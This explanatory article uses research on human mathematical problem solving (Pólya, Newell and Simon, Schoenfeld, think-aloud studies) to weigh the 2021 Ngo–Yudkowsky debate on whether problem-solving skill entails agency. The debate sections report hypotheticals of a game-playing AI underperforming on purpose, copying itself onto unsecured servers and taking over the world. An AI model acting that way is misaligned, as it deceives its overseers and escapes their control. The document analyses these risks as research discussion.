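# Human mathematical problem solving as evidence on whether solving hard problems requires agency

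## What was claimed in 2021, and what part do human mathematicians play in it?

Mathematical problem solving is the work of finding an answer or a proof when no known routine produces one. Psychologists have observed people doing it for about a century, and mathematicians have written about how they think they do it themselves. Their findings bear on a question from the theory of artificial intelligence: can a mind be very good at hard problems without also being an agent, that is, without having goals of its own and acting to achieve them? In people, the two often occur together. Someone who proves a difficult theorem may also have chosen the problem, worked on it for years, persuaded a department to fund the time and hurried to publish before a rival. That alone doesn't show whether proving the theorem required the other behavior.

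If skill at solving hard problems can be cleanly separated from agency, engineers could build a machine that proves theorems and has no other aims. Otherwise, a machine that became good enough at theorems would also gain other, unwanted abilities. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this on 5 and 8 September 2021, in a chatroom that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had set up for the purpose. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, was extremely difficult. Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful, partly because he expected AI systems to do most of the alignment work themselves. He saw this work as solving intellectual problems, which he distinguished from achieving outcomes in the world. He began with theorem proving, which in 2021 only humans did at research level, because it looked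 like a clearer case than science.

Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarise the debate by naming his main idea or primary argument, since what he says depends on where the other person gets stuck. He repeated the request that November, when Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, drafted a newsletter summary that referred to his "main argument". In his exchange with Shah, Yudkowsky explained that he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. His remarks about mathematicians are among these answers, and some of them are weaker claims when read with the question than they seem on their own.

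### Choosing by results

Ngo suggested early on that people might build AIs that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less agentic. Yudkowsky answered by describing hard problems as searches over possible inputs. Each input x has a result R(x), a function S scores that result, and the solver looks for an x that makes S(R(x)) large. For a proof, x could be a possible next step, R(x) the position in which that step leaves the prover, and S a judgement of how much closer the prover is to the theorem.

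Yudkowsky calls thinking that selects its outputs by what they would lead to "consequentialist cognition". The term has no moral content here, unlike in philosophy, where consequentialism is the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. A commenter under the published log glossed it as means-ends reasoning and traced the usage to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, which describes a chimpanzee choosing between two keys. One key opens the first of five boxes, each holding the key to the next, with food in the last, transparent box. The other opens a chain of five boxes that leads to nothing. Chimpanzees can learn to choose correctly, which requires reasoning backwards from the food.

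Yudkowsky's everyday example is a person finding food in different environments. In a city they walk to a shop and pay, while on an empty coast they may pry mussels off rocks, which takes almost none of the same movements. Because the person gets food either way, Yudkowsky inferred that something inside them must in effect be searching for motor signals that lead to food. In a later conversation, he and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed when a system deserves the label. Yudkowsky's test was whether the system reaches much the same outcome from different starting points, in a way that would be improbable if nothing were steering.

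This is a test of outcomes, so it leaves the mechanism open. A steady result can come from weighing options on the spot or from stored patterns that past success has tuned, as Yudkowsky allowed for a cat that catches mice. Ngo gave the human example of a poet who might plan only a few words ahead, consider a couple of possibilities at each point, and still end up with a long, highly polished poem. The example raises the question of whether this counts as planning. Yudkowsky replied that planning is one way to succeed at search, and that for his purposes the strength of the search mattered more than its details.

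Yudkowsky took the idea further when Ngo asked why a planning system could not be non-consequentialist about the plans it produces, just as the visual cortex recognises objects without pursuing a goal. He thought this was like asking for "nonwet water". A plan is a route to an outcome, he argued, so anything that reliably produces good plans is selecting by outcomes, even if it has no mind. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, restated this as the view that the consequentialism is in the plan, not in the cognition. A plan that works has to survive changes in circumstances, and its steps must not undo one another, as they would if one step traded five oranges for two apples and the next traded those apples for four oranges. Yudkowsky saw something similar in arithmetic, where a long chain of correct reasoning ends in a statement that is still true of numbers, although the reasoner never checks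 each line against every number.

Taken that far, the claim is nearly true by definition. Soares made a similar point about a person's mental picture of a maze, which matches the maze to exactly the extent that they use evidence about its walls properly. He meant this to feel fairly tautological. Likewise, any finished proof leads to its theorem, and no study of mathematicians could show otherwise. Studies can show whether solvers think by producing steps and judging them against a goal, and what else in a person has to be working while they do it.

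### The premises about people

Ngo had said that mathematics seemed to him much more about pattern recognition than the job of a chief executive, which requires coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Yudkowsky replied that "Human math is very much about goals", because people want to prove subtheorems on the way to proving theorems. A mathematician who cannot prove a theorem directly looks for an intermediate statement that would help, and proving that statement becomes the goal for an afternoon or a year. Observers can check this modest description of method, but it covers only goals inside a proof. Yudkowsky's reply did not address long-term memory or motivation, and one can at least imagine a person who looks for subtheorems all day and cares about nothing beyond the proof.

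Earlier in the discussion, Ngo had proposed a thought experiment about an AI that learns to prove theorems it is given, perhaps with one system setting the problems and another solving them. He guessed that it could become far better at this than any human without having goals about the real world. As partial evidence, he cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little agency. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo's estimates were predictably biased, because someone who does not know what theorem proving takes will imagine the abilities involved as more separate than they are. He said that humans prove theorems by reusing their reasoning about chipped handaxes and about other humans, and that anyone who knew how they do it would find it more plausible that skill at theorems could spread to making handaxes and manipulating people.

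He supported this with evolutionary history. People have a visual cortex and no cortex for designing cars, yet they design cars. Natural selection favoured toolmaking and scheming against rivals, and the same genes built brains that could manage nuclear power, though nuclear power played no part in that selection. As an analogy, he said that whatever learns to drive red cars well will be very close to being able to drive blue ones, whether or not anybody wanted that.

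On Yudkowsky's account, people could think about tools and rivals before they did mathematics, and they reused that thinking for mathematics. The worry about a theorem prover, however, depends on the reverse happening, with a machine that learns mathematics becoming able to think about tools and rivals. If one common core serves both, the order may not matter. But if mathematics uses only part of the older abilities, a machine that learned mathematics alone might acquire that part and lack the rest. Evidence that people reuse practical or social thinking in proofs would therefore support his premise but leave his inference incomplete.

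A third, broader premise came up on 8 September, when Ngo asked what in humans comes closest to real consequentialism. Yudkowsky replied that humans contain fragments that together imperfectly approximate it, and that what people do works only insofar as the approximation holds. He compared anyone who doubted this to someone who thinks their engine can escape the laws of thermodynamics because it looks nothing like the idealised engine in a physics textbook. He also thought that human departures from the ideal begin to fade among the most capable people, and gave the mathematician John von Neumann as his example.

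Yudkowsky cited no studies of mathematicians for any of this. He admitted that he had not found a way to make other people see the common structure, and said this was why he kept returning to the argument about bias. Ngo pointed to the opposite bias, our tendency to lump different human abilities together when we don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears, or of the separate brain areas that serve them, would be much more likely to assume that any sentient creature must both see and hear. Ignorance can therefore make abilities look either more separate or more unified than they are, and neither man had a measure of which error was larger. Knowing in some detail how human solvers work can reduce both errors.

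### Ngo's replies

Ngo did not dispute that intellectual power and the pursuit of power go together in people. In his written summary of the first conversation, he objected that our ignorance of how intelligence works makes it easy to assume that traits which co-occur in humans will also co-occur in future AIs. Human brains, he argued, are poorly optimised for scientific research and well optimised for seeking power over the world. Our ancestors lived in bodies in a harsh environment and in societies that rewarded power-seeking, and the genome could pass on so little information that each generation had to relearn what its parents knew. Training a neural network on mathematics applies much less pressure of this sort. More generally, two traits found together in people are both products of human history, and a different history might produce one without the other.

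Ngo also said that people pursue goals because of emotions and reward signals with deep evolutionary roots, and that without them we would be much safer "but not that much worse at pattern recognition". Yudkowsky did not contest the psychology. He answered that if supreme pattern recognition were enough for a pivotal act, meaning one that stops everyone else from building a catastrophic AI, then research should turn to it at once. If Ngo's claim about people is right, someone whose drives have faded should keep a good part of their intellectual ability, or at least their ability to recognise patterns. How much of their mathematical ability they would keep depends on how much of mathematics is pattern recognition, which is what the two men disagreed about.

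Ngo considered staying on task another separate skill. He imagined an agent that had learned to do scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be excellent at finding patterns in the data, but after a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because its training had never required a long memory. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting how far back a system can attend was among the obvious precautions. But he doubted that the limit would hold by itself, and recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had trained on sequences of roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold increase surprising. A hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little, though he assumed that it would come eventually.

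### What Yudkowsky granted

Both concessions about theorem provers came in the first conversation. In one, Yudkowsky supposed that aliens would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement in number theory whose proof was then in dispute. He said there would then be a plausible way to save the world. One could try to build a shallow mind that memorised an enormous number of proof patterns through self-play and relied on broad memory and deep search, without ever abstracting mathematics as deeply as humans do. He wasn't sure it would work, but nothing in his model of intelligence ruled it out. The concession does not cover the stronger system Ngo said he had in mind, which would understand mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps understand nothing else.

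Yudkowsky made the other concession right after his sentence about human mathematics and goals. He said a different kind of mathematician might work more like GPT-3 in the parts that nobody can inspect. It would still need something around those parts to direct the search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which combines a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible moves. But that outer framework might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. It would plausibly be much easier, then, to build a mathematician that was superhuman at formal theorem proving "but not agentic". So although Yudkowsky said that mathematics is about goals, he also allowed that a machine might have goals within a proof and still lack agency.

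Yudkowsky also hedged the wider claim. When Ngo paraphrased him as holding that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks will need a general and flexible search, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary for every mind one could design. His claim was about what the first such systems would probably be like if people built them by methods resembling those of 2021. He added that theorem proving would plausibly spread into dangerous abilities more slowly than other skills would. Science worried him more, since it involves forming hypotheses about the real world and designing experiments, and designing an experiment means searching for a set-up with particular causal consequences. He suspected that even this distinction between mathematics and science might be wrong, because human mathematics also involves inferring the causes of sensory experience, though he did not explain how.

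After the second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how different search is from agency. Ngo described an AI that receives a hypothetical scenario and names the best plan for reaching some goal in it. He thought such a system does consequentialist reasoning but is not a consequentialist, because a consequentialist would also use that skill to choose actions that achieve goals. Yudkowsky thought the description was coherent and the system possibly somewhat safer. But he replied that the planner would become the dangerous kind if it were given the actual world as its scenario, with no other change inside it.

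### Four parts of agency

The word "agency" caused some of the trouble. Ngo called "agentic" underspecified on the first day, and Yudkowsky later told Shah that he would ask anyone hung up on the word "agent" to do without it. Ngo's summary roughly defined agency as having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long timeframes. This definition combines things that can occur separately in a person. The part that belongs to problem solving itself is goal-directed search, which means generating possible steps and keeping or dropping them according to whether they bring a stated goal closer. The search for subtheorems is an example. A student taking an exam does the same thing for three hours, on questions that someone else wrote.

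Broader agency is whatever goes beyond solving a given problem. Part of it is self-starting, which means beginning an activity without an outside prompt. A retired engineer who picks up a geometry puzzle shows some of this, unlike the examination candidate. Another part is persistence, which means holding an aim over days, months or years despite failure and distraction. Ngo's forgetful experimenter lacked it. A third is choice of aims, which means deciding for oneself which problems or ends to pursue. Someone can persist without choosing the aim, as when a doctoral student works for four years on a question that a supervisor picked.

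The last part is reach, which means acting on the world and on other people to serve one's aims. Mathematicians do this when they recruit a collaborator or persuade a committee to fund them. Taking over the world, the outcome Yudkowsky feared, is the most extreme form of reach.

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, shows that a program can search a great deal without having much reach. When Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed DeepMind's game-playing systems, Yudkowsky rated them as more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, because searching through possible moves is such a large part of how they work. Yet he called AlphaGo only narrowly consequentialist. He said a more alarming Go player might, without being trained to, play badly on purpose so that people who thought they had a chance would play it more often and it could win more games in total. It might also copy itself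 onto poorly defended servers and win games there. Such behaviour would be reach, and AlphaGo, which searched only through moves in the game, did none of it.

### Three senses of "bound up"

The claim that problem solving is bound up with agency may mean that agency is necessary for it. This has to be tested separately for each part of agency, since search might be necessary even if reach is not. A part is more likely to be necessary if capable solvers always show it, and if they can no longer solve problems when they lose it but keep their other abilities. A single well-documented exception would seriously weaken the case. If a patient no longer began anything unprompted but still solved hard problems set by someone else, self-starting would not be necessary for solving, even in humans. The problems would have to be hard in the relevant way, because a ten-minute puzzle doesn't test persistence.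 Such a patient would refute a claim that summaries of Yudkowsky's views have sometimes attributed to him, and that he disowned when he corrected Ngo's "will need to".

A weaker sense is that mathematics and agency use the same mental machinery, so anyone equipped for one has much of what the other requires. The handaxe premise is a claim of this kind. It would gain support if injuries that impair people's management of their own affairs also impaired their mathematics, or if proving theorems turned out to draw on the same processes as making tools and reading other people's intentions. It would lose support from dissociations, in which one ability is lost and the other survives, especially if some people lost only the first and others only the second. Some shared abilities are too general to count. Proving a theorem and running a company both take attention and working memory, but so does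 following a recipe. For Yudkowsky's purpose, the shared part has to be the one that chooses steps by their results, and it has to be usable in the world as well as in mathematics.

Ngo's objection is in effect that problem-solving ability and agency may occur together in people for reasons unrelated to how problems get solved. Surveys and life histories are the most direct evidence of whether they do occur together, since they can show whether strong solvers also tend to be more ambitious or more effective outside mathematics. A correlation would not establish the cause, because it could come from shared mental machinery or from schooling that rewards talent and drive together. Published life histories also overrepresent mathematicians with high agency, for reasons that have little to do with what it takes to prove a theorem. Becoming known as a mathematician takes a career, and a career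 takes persistence and some skill with other people.

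## What are Pólya's heuristics, and do they describe a search for a goal?

Yudkowsky said that mathematicians prove subtheorems on the way to theorems, a practice that teachers of mathematics had recommended for decades. The classic source is *How to Solve It* (1945), in which the mathematician George Pólya collected heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest a promising step without guaranteeing success. Pólya divided the work into four phases. Solvers first make sure they understand the problem by identifying the unknown, the data and the condition that connects them. They then devise a plan, carry it out while checking each step, and finally look back to test the result or to see whether the method would work on a different problem. Most of the heuristics belong to the planning phase. Pólya phrased them as questions for solvers to ask themselves, such as whether they have seen the same problem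 in a slightly different form.

### Starting from the goal, and exploring without one

Working backwards starts from the goal. Suppose two straight lines cross at V, and P is another point on one of them. The task is to construct, with straightedge and compass, a circle that touches both lines, one of them at P. Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who turned to studying how people solve problems, explains in *Learning to Think Mathematically* (1992) that the most direct way to start is to draw a figure that already includes the circle and prove what properties the circle must have.

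The solver labels the circle's centre C and the point where the circle touches the second line Q, then draws segments from C to V, P and Q. These segments are not in the problem, and Pólya calls adding them introducing an auxiliary element. A radius meets a tangent at a right angle, so C must lie on the perpendicular to the first line at P. The triangles CPV and CQV both have right angles, share the side CV and have equal sides CP and CQ, so they are congruent and CV bisects the angle between the lines. The centre is where the perpendicular crosses the bisector, and both are standard constructions.

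Solving an easier related problem often starts from the goal too. Suppose the task is to prove that (p²+1)(q²+1)(r²+1)(s²+1)/(pqrs) is at least 16 for positive numbers p, q, r and s. The expression is a product of four factors of the form (x²+1)/x, so it is enough to prove that (x²+1)/x is at least 2 for every positive x and multiply the four inequalities together. Since (x−1)² is never negative, x²+1 is at least 2x, and dividing by x gives the result. The solver picks this smaller inequality as a subgoal because it would yield the larger one.

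Varying the condition is a looser heuristic. In a class that Selden and Selden describe, Schoenfeld asked whether a square would fit inside a triangle with all four corners on the triangle's sides. When he asked what would be easier to fit than a square, a student suggested a rectangle. The rectangles that fit range continuously from short and wide to tall and thin, so one of them must be a square. This proved that the square exists but didn't show how to construct it.

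Specialising, which means trying particular cases, can begin without a target. To find a formula for 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + … + 1/(n(n+1)), a student can add up the first term, then the first two, and so on, getting 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. These sums suggest the formula n/(n+1), which the student can then try to prove. While doing the additions, the student could not have said which result would count as progress.

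Only some of the advice in Pólya's list is goal-directed. In the goal-directed parts, he tells solvers to look at the unknown and think of a familiar problem with the same unknown, and he asks whether they could change the unknown or the data to bring the two closer together. But nearly all the questions assume that the solver already has a problem. The closest the list comes to choosing one is its last question, which asks whether the result or method could be used elsewhere. Pólya discussed determination separately from the list.

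### Search through a space of possibilities

According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), Allen Newell attended Pólya's classes as a physics student at Stanford, and they made him think about the processes of discovery. In the 1950s he and Herbert Simon began writing computer programs to solve problems that people find difficult, and comparing the programs with people. *Human Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1971) summarises their theory, in which a person represents a task as a problem space. The space consists of states, which are the positions a solver could be in, and operators, which are the moves between states. A goal test determines whether a state is a solution. In a proof, a state is the list of statements established so far, an operator is a permitted inference, and the test is whether the theorem is on the list.

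Such spaces grow quickly. With b choices at each of d steps, there are bᵈ possible sequences, so ten choices at each of ten steps make ten billion. If the solver knows of a statement exactly halfway to the theorem, reaching it takes at most 100,000 tries, and so does getting from there to the theorem. The total is at most 200,000, which is smaller by a factor of 50,000. Even a solver who has to try a thousand candidates to find a good subgoal would search at most 200 million sequences, a fiftieth of the original number.

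A heuristic can also reduce the number of choices at each step. If it picks out two promising inferences from every ten, and the right one is always among them, only 1,024 sequences remain. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, was selective in this way, typically searching trees of about 50 branches for its more difficult proofs. If it had tried everything, the number of possibilities to examine would have had hundreds or thousands of digits. Simon and Newell considered such heuristics central to all the human problem solving that anyone had studied.

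The Logic Theorist is good evidence that selective search is enough for some proofs, since the program had no aims beyond proving the theorem it was given. It is weaker evidence about people. Simon and Newell acknowledged important differences between its processes and those of human solvers, and said the early evidence that it found proofs the way people do was slender.

The heuristic most associated with Newell and Simon is means-ends analysis, which their General Problem Solver used. The solver compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference and chooses an operator that reduces it. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a page on an instructional design website, reproduces part of a run. The program has derived "(P or Q) and R", and its target is "(Q or P) and R". It finds that the left-hand parts differ, sets the goal of reducing that difference and applies a rule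 that swaps the two sides of an "or". It then compares the expressions again, finds them identical and stops. Pólya recommended much the same thing, less exactly, when he asked solvers to bring the unknown and the data closer together.

Problems have goals by definition. Lester (2013), in *Thoughts About Research On Mathematical Problem-Solving Instruction*, compared definitions of "problem" from different schools of psychology and found that they all involve a goal the solver cannot immediately reach. Newell and Simon's theory makes a further claim, which could be false, about how people choose their steps. Lester found the usual definitions unhelpful for teaching. He and Paul Kehle had proposed a description in which solvers draw on experience, knowledge and intuition to resolve "some tension or ambiguity". This could include someone who is puzzled by a pattern and can't yet state what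 they are trying to show.

### Two polynomials with reversed coefficients

One of Schoenfeld's problems starts like that. Let P(x) = aₙxⁿ + … + a₁x + a₀, where a₀ and aₙ are not zero, and let Q(x) = a₀xⁿ + … + aₙ₋₁x + aₙ, which has the same coefficients in reverse order. How are the roots of P (the values of x that make it zero) related to the roots of Q?

In the solution below, a step counts as a subgoal if the solver takes it in order to get closer to a stated goal, as exploration if they take it to see what they find, and as recognition if they notice something familiar.

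1. Subgoal: find an example whose roots are easy to see. The solver has no general procedure for finding roots, so they build a polynomial out of factors, P(x) = (2x+1)(x+4)(3x−2). Its roots are −1/2, −4 and 2/3.
2. Exploration: reverse the coefficients and look. Multiplying out gives P(x) = 6x³ + 23x² − 6x − 8, so Q(x) = −8x³ − 6x² + 23x + 6. This factors as (x+2)(4x+1)(3−2x), with roots −2, −1/4 and 3/2.
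3. Recognition: the roots of Q are the reciprocals of the roots of P. The coefficients inside each factor have changed places as well, so that 2x+1 has become x+2.
4. Subgoal: prove that whenever r is a root of P, 1/r is a root of Q. The solver now has a definite statement to aim at.
5. Subgoal: working back from that statement, find an equation that connects Q(1/r), which has to be zero, with P(r), which is zero.
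6. Recognition: P(1/x) = aₙ/xⁿ + … + a₁/x + a₀, and multiplying this by xⁿ gives aₙ + aₙ₋₁x + … + a₀xⁿ. That is Q(x), so Q(x) = xⁿP(1/x).
7. Subgoal: finish the proof. Since P(0) = a₀, which is not zero, r is not zero either. Putting x = 1/r gives Q(1/r) = (1/r)ⁿP(r) = 0. In the other direction, if s is a root of Q, then s is not zero because Q(0) = aₙ, and sⁿP(1/s) = 0 means that 1/s is a root of P.

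Before step 3, the solver can't measure their distance from the answer because they don't know what it looks like, but they can still tell a useful example from a useless one. Schoenfeld did so when he talked through this problem for students, in a monologue reprinted in the American Federation of Teachers' *Cognitive Apprenticeship*. He began with the general quadratics ax² + bx + c and cx² + bx + a. The quadratic formula gives their roots the same numerator, −b ± √(b²−4ac), over 2a in one case and 2c in the other. He found this suggestive, gave it a minute or two, and then turned to examples he could factor. The formulas already contained the answer, because the root of the first quadratic with the plus sign, multiplied by the root of the second with the minus sign, equals 1.

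Schoenfeld was demonstrating a method and presumably knew the answer, so the monologue is better as an illustration of search than as evidence of how people search. It fits the definition of goal-directed search fairly well, even in its exploratory part, because he dropped an approach when it seemed to lead nowhere. Recognition could have replaced most of this work, since someone who has seen the trick in step 6 before can start there and finish in seconds without trying any examples.

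### Does learning the heuristics help?

Pólya's descriptions seem right to mathematicians, but for about thirty years there was little evidence that learning his heuristics made people better at solving problems. In his 1992 review, Schoenfeld cites experiments by Wilson in 1967 and Smith in 1973, in which students learned supposedly general heuristics but did not transfer them to new areas. Other studies found that students who used heuristics scored higher on tests, but the effects were small, and stronger students may use more heuristics anyway. By 1979 the mathematics educator E. G. Begle thought the search for a few strategies to teach everyone was far too simplistic, because strategies often depended on the problem and the student.

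Artificial intelligence researchers made little use of Pólya's heuristics. Newell summed up Pólya's standing in the field as "Polya revered and Polya ignored", because they thought him wise but too informal to build on. According to Selden and Selden, mathematicians who coached students for the Putnam, a difficult university competition, told Schoenfeld that the heuristics were of little or no use.

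Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, studied seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley and randomly chose four for training in heuristics. All seven first took a test of five problems, with up to 20 minutes for each, and thought aloud as they worked. Over the next two weeks, they all spent the same time on the same 20 practice problems and saw the same solutions. They then took a second test of five new problems.

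Only the trained students received a list of five strategies: draw a diagram, look for an inductive argument if the problem contains a whole number n, argue by contradiction or contrapositive, try a similar problem with fewer variables, and establish subgoals. Notes beside their solutions showed where a strategy was used. They also practised one strategy per session, while the other students got the problems in scrambled order. Schoenfeld taught both groups with tape recordings so that his enthusiasm would not favour either.

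| Student | Strategy training | Solved before (of 5) | Solved after (of 5) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | No | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| S2 | No | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| S3 | No | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| S4 | Yes | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| S5 | Yes | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| S6 | Yes | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| S7 | Yes | 0 | 2 | +2 |

Every trained student improved by more than every untrained one. If training made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 35. However, two trained students and two of the untrained students finished with the same score, two problems solved.

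What the students said as they worked makes it more plausible that the strategies themselves were responsible. On the second test, three of the four trained students solved the inequality with p, q, r and s by reducing the number of variables. None of the untrained students completed it, although one had worked out the strategy for herself from the practice problems and came close. Another problem asked how many subsets a set of n elements has. All four trained students solved it. None of the untrained students did, and none of them tried small values of n. The untrained students could afterwards quote some of the practice problems almost word for word, but remembering the problems had not been enough for them to see what the problems had in common.

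The conditions strongly favoured the heuristics. Schoenfeld chose problems that the five strategies would solve, and the trained students had the list in front of them throughout the second test. Every five minutes he told everyone to stop and reconsider, and told the trained students to look at the list too. One of them was doing complicated algebra on the inequality until the first reminder, when she checked the list, picked the right strategy and solved the problem. Schoenfeld thought several problems would have gone unsolved without the reminders. He was himself providing some of the control, or monitoring of progress, that he later studied in recordings of people working without such help.

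The results for contradiction and subgoals were inconclusive. Schoenfeld said it had been naive to expect five practice problems to teach subgoals. He had come to see the term as a convenient label for a whole class of skills. The experiment therefore does not settle whether people can learn to use subgoals, the strategy closest to Yudkowsky's description of mathematics.

### One name, many strategies

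Schoenfeld came to think that people could recognise most of Pólya's heuristics if they already knew how to use them, but otherwise couldn't tell from the descriptions what to do. His main example is "try special cases", because the useful cases differ from problem to problem. For the sum of k/(k+1)! from k = 1 to n, they are n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which give 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24 and suggest the formula 1 − 1/(n+1)!. Trying n = 1, 2, 3 on the problem about reversed polynomials can be fruitless, and it helps more to choose a polynomial that factors easily. For a sequence in which each term is the average of the previous two, the useful case is to start with 0 and 1, which gives 0, 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and so on, approaching 2/3.

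Schoenfeld thought this heading covered a dozen more strategies, and that the same was true of almost all of Pólya's heuristics. He reported that students could learn the narrower versions. But teaching them raises what Selden and Selden call the specificity problem. A heuristic such as "find an easier problem" is too vague to use, but it has too many specific versions to teach them all. Solvers also need to know something about series, polynomials or sequences to choose the right version, so even a general-sounding heuristic depends on knowledge of particular subjects.

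### The objection from domain knowledge

Sweller, Clark and Kirschner (2010) went further in *Teaching general problem solving does not lead to mathematical skills or knowledge*. They accepted that students could learn to use strategies like Pólya's, but argued that no body of randomised, controlled experiments had shown that this made them better at solving problems. They attributed mathematical skill to a large store of schemas, which are remembered patterns that let a person classify a problem by the moves that solve it. They recommended studying worked examples, which they thought had ample experimental support.

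Schoenfeld called the target of Sweller and colleagues a straw man. In a reply quoted in *Latest Doceamus against inquiry-based learning* (Hake, 2010), he argued that there are techniques of mathematical problem solving, as distinct from "general problem solving", and plenty of evidence that students can learn them. His 1979 experiment supports him, but it had only seven students, and Sweller and colleagues were asking for a body of evidence. A much larger study by Randall Charles and Frank Lester in 1984 followed several hundred pupils in more than 40 classrooms for a school year. Lester later wrote that the teaching had greatly improved several key components of the pupils' problem solving. But the teaching combined ten different actions, and the researchers couldn't observe the classrooms systematically, so it is hard to know how much the heuristics contributed.

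The two sides disagree more about what to teach than about how people think. Schoenfeld's narrower strategies are tied to particular kinds of problem, and he too considered a large store of knowledge essential. He added that mathematicians also use a wide range of strategies on non-routine problems. The untrained students in his experiment had studied four solutions by induction and still did not think of using it, which is some evidence against the view that worked examples alone are enough.

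### What is general in human problem solving

Sweller and colleagues do believe in one general method, means-ends analysis. They wrote that most people use a version of it on unfamiliar problems, and that there is no evidence that it can be taught, because people already use it automatically. Wees (2012), in *Derek Muller*, quotes an exchange in which Sweller called general thinking skill "biologically primary", meaning that people have evolved to acquire it without lessons. The psychologist John Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, also gave means-ends analysis a central place. He thought that Newell and Simon's analysis of it could serve as a general description of the structure of human cognition, if combined with an account of how practice strengthens particular skills. Critics of teaching heuristics can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that people have a general-purpose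 way of reasoning towards goals.

Selden and Selden report that means-ends analysis works well on logic puzzles but is almost useless in subjects rich in content, such as mathematics. The polynomial problem suggests why. At step 5 the solver can see that they have to remove the difference between Q(1/r) and P(r). To do that, they have to notice that the two differ only by a factor of rⁿ, and the general method doesn't supply that algebra. If people solve problems with a short general procedure and a great deal of specific knowledge, that would explain both why they approach unfamiliar problems in similar ways and why being good at one kind of problem helps so little with another.

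Some evidence suggests that people plan in similar ways inside and outside mathematics. Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth gave people a map of an imaginary town and more errands than they could do in a day. Their subjects moved back and forth between an overall plan and its details, and a detail could lead them to replace the whole plan. Schoenfeld saw parallels with the way people work on mathematics. But similar behaviour may not come from shared mental mechanisms. Simon and Newell argued that the task largely determines how an adaptive system behaves, so the system's own workings show mainly when a task strains its limits. They found only a few broad features that were constant across people and tasks, such as doing one thing at a time and holding only a few items in short-term memory. Two tasks with many steps and a fixed end might produce similar searches in minds that have little else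 in common.

The teaching studies suggest that mathematical skill doesn't spread easily. Wilson's and Smith's students failed to apply heuristics in new areas, which seems a much smaller step than going from proving theorems to making handaxes or manipulating people. Yudkowsky could reply that every student already had the general method before the first lesson. The experiments measured what a few weeks of teaching added, so they couldn't have detected a method that all the students, trained and untrained, were already using.

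## What do expert solvers do when they think aloud?

Schoenfeld reminded the students in his 1979 experiment to stop and reconsider, but people who work alone have to remind themselves. This is part of control, which means tracking one's progress and deciding whether to continue, change or abandon an approach. A finished proof shows very little of this, because mathematicians leave out the approaches they abandoned. To observe control, researchers ask people to talk while they work and then study the record of what they say, called a think-aloud protocol.

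### What people can report

Herbert Simon and the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson worked out the theory behind the method in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), where they argued that people can reliably report whatever they are attending to at the moment. Someone multiplying in their head already has "carry the 2" in words and only has to say it, while someone picturing a triangle has to put the picture into words first. That takes extra work but shouldn't change what they think about. Asking people for their reasons is riskier, because they may never have attended to those reasons and would then have to guess at them as an outsider would.

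In one of their examples, a researcher asks someone who has solved a problem whether they used subgoals, and the person says yes. That proves little, because the person could say yes without remembering anything they did. It is much better evidence if the person immediately names particular subgoals that are relevant to the problem and fit whatever else is known about how they solved it. By this standard, a mathematician's or Yudkowsky's general statement that mathematics is about goals is weak evidence.

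*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) explains how to get a trustworthy record of people's thinking. Researchers should ask them to concentrate on the problem and say their thoughts aloud, without describing or explaining them to anyone. People, especially students, are used to explaining themselves, so they should first practise on something simple, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in their heads. The resulting record is mostly fragments, such as "fourteen" and "let's see". People who explain their thinking to a listener are more coherent, but explaining often changes how well they do, usually for the better.

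Even a good record is incomplete, because people can't voice thoughts that occur automatically. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* notes this limit in a study of medical diagnosis. A mathematician who recognises a familiar pattern may therefore report only the resulting idea. This matters for the dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Thinking aloud captures deliberate steps towards a goal better than pattern recognition, so it probably makes mathematics look more like Yudkowsky's description than it is.

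### Does talking change the thinking?

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested 24 students on four tasks, with and without thinking aloud. Talking lowered their accuracy by 14 percentage points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads, which was unsurprising because the task already puts a heavy load on memory. But it raised their accuracy by 20 points when they chose the better of two gambles, a task where Ericsson and Simon's theory predicted no effect on accuracy. It made no significant difference to accuracy on anagrams or visual puzzles. When the students recalled their thoughts after finishing, they forgot a good deal and made some things up. Russo and colleagues also noted that the accuracy of reports made during a task is nearly impossible to check, because there is seldom another record of the same thoughts.

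The review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that thinking aloud had no overall effect on performance unless researchers asked for extra information, such as explanations. The review adds that the effect may depend on the task.

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment. They asked 640 people to talk while playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Another 60 people played without being asked to talk. On the same problems, the talkers solved 49% and the others 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Talkers took about seven seconds longer on average. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking slowed people down without changing their approach.

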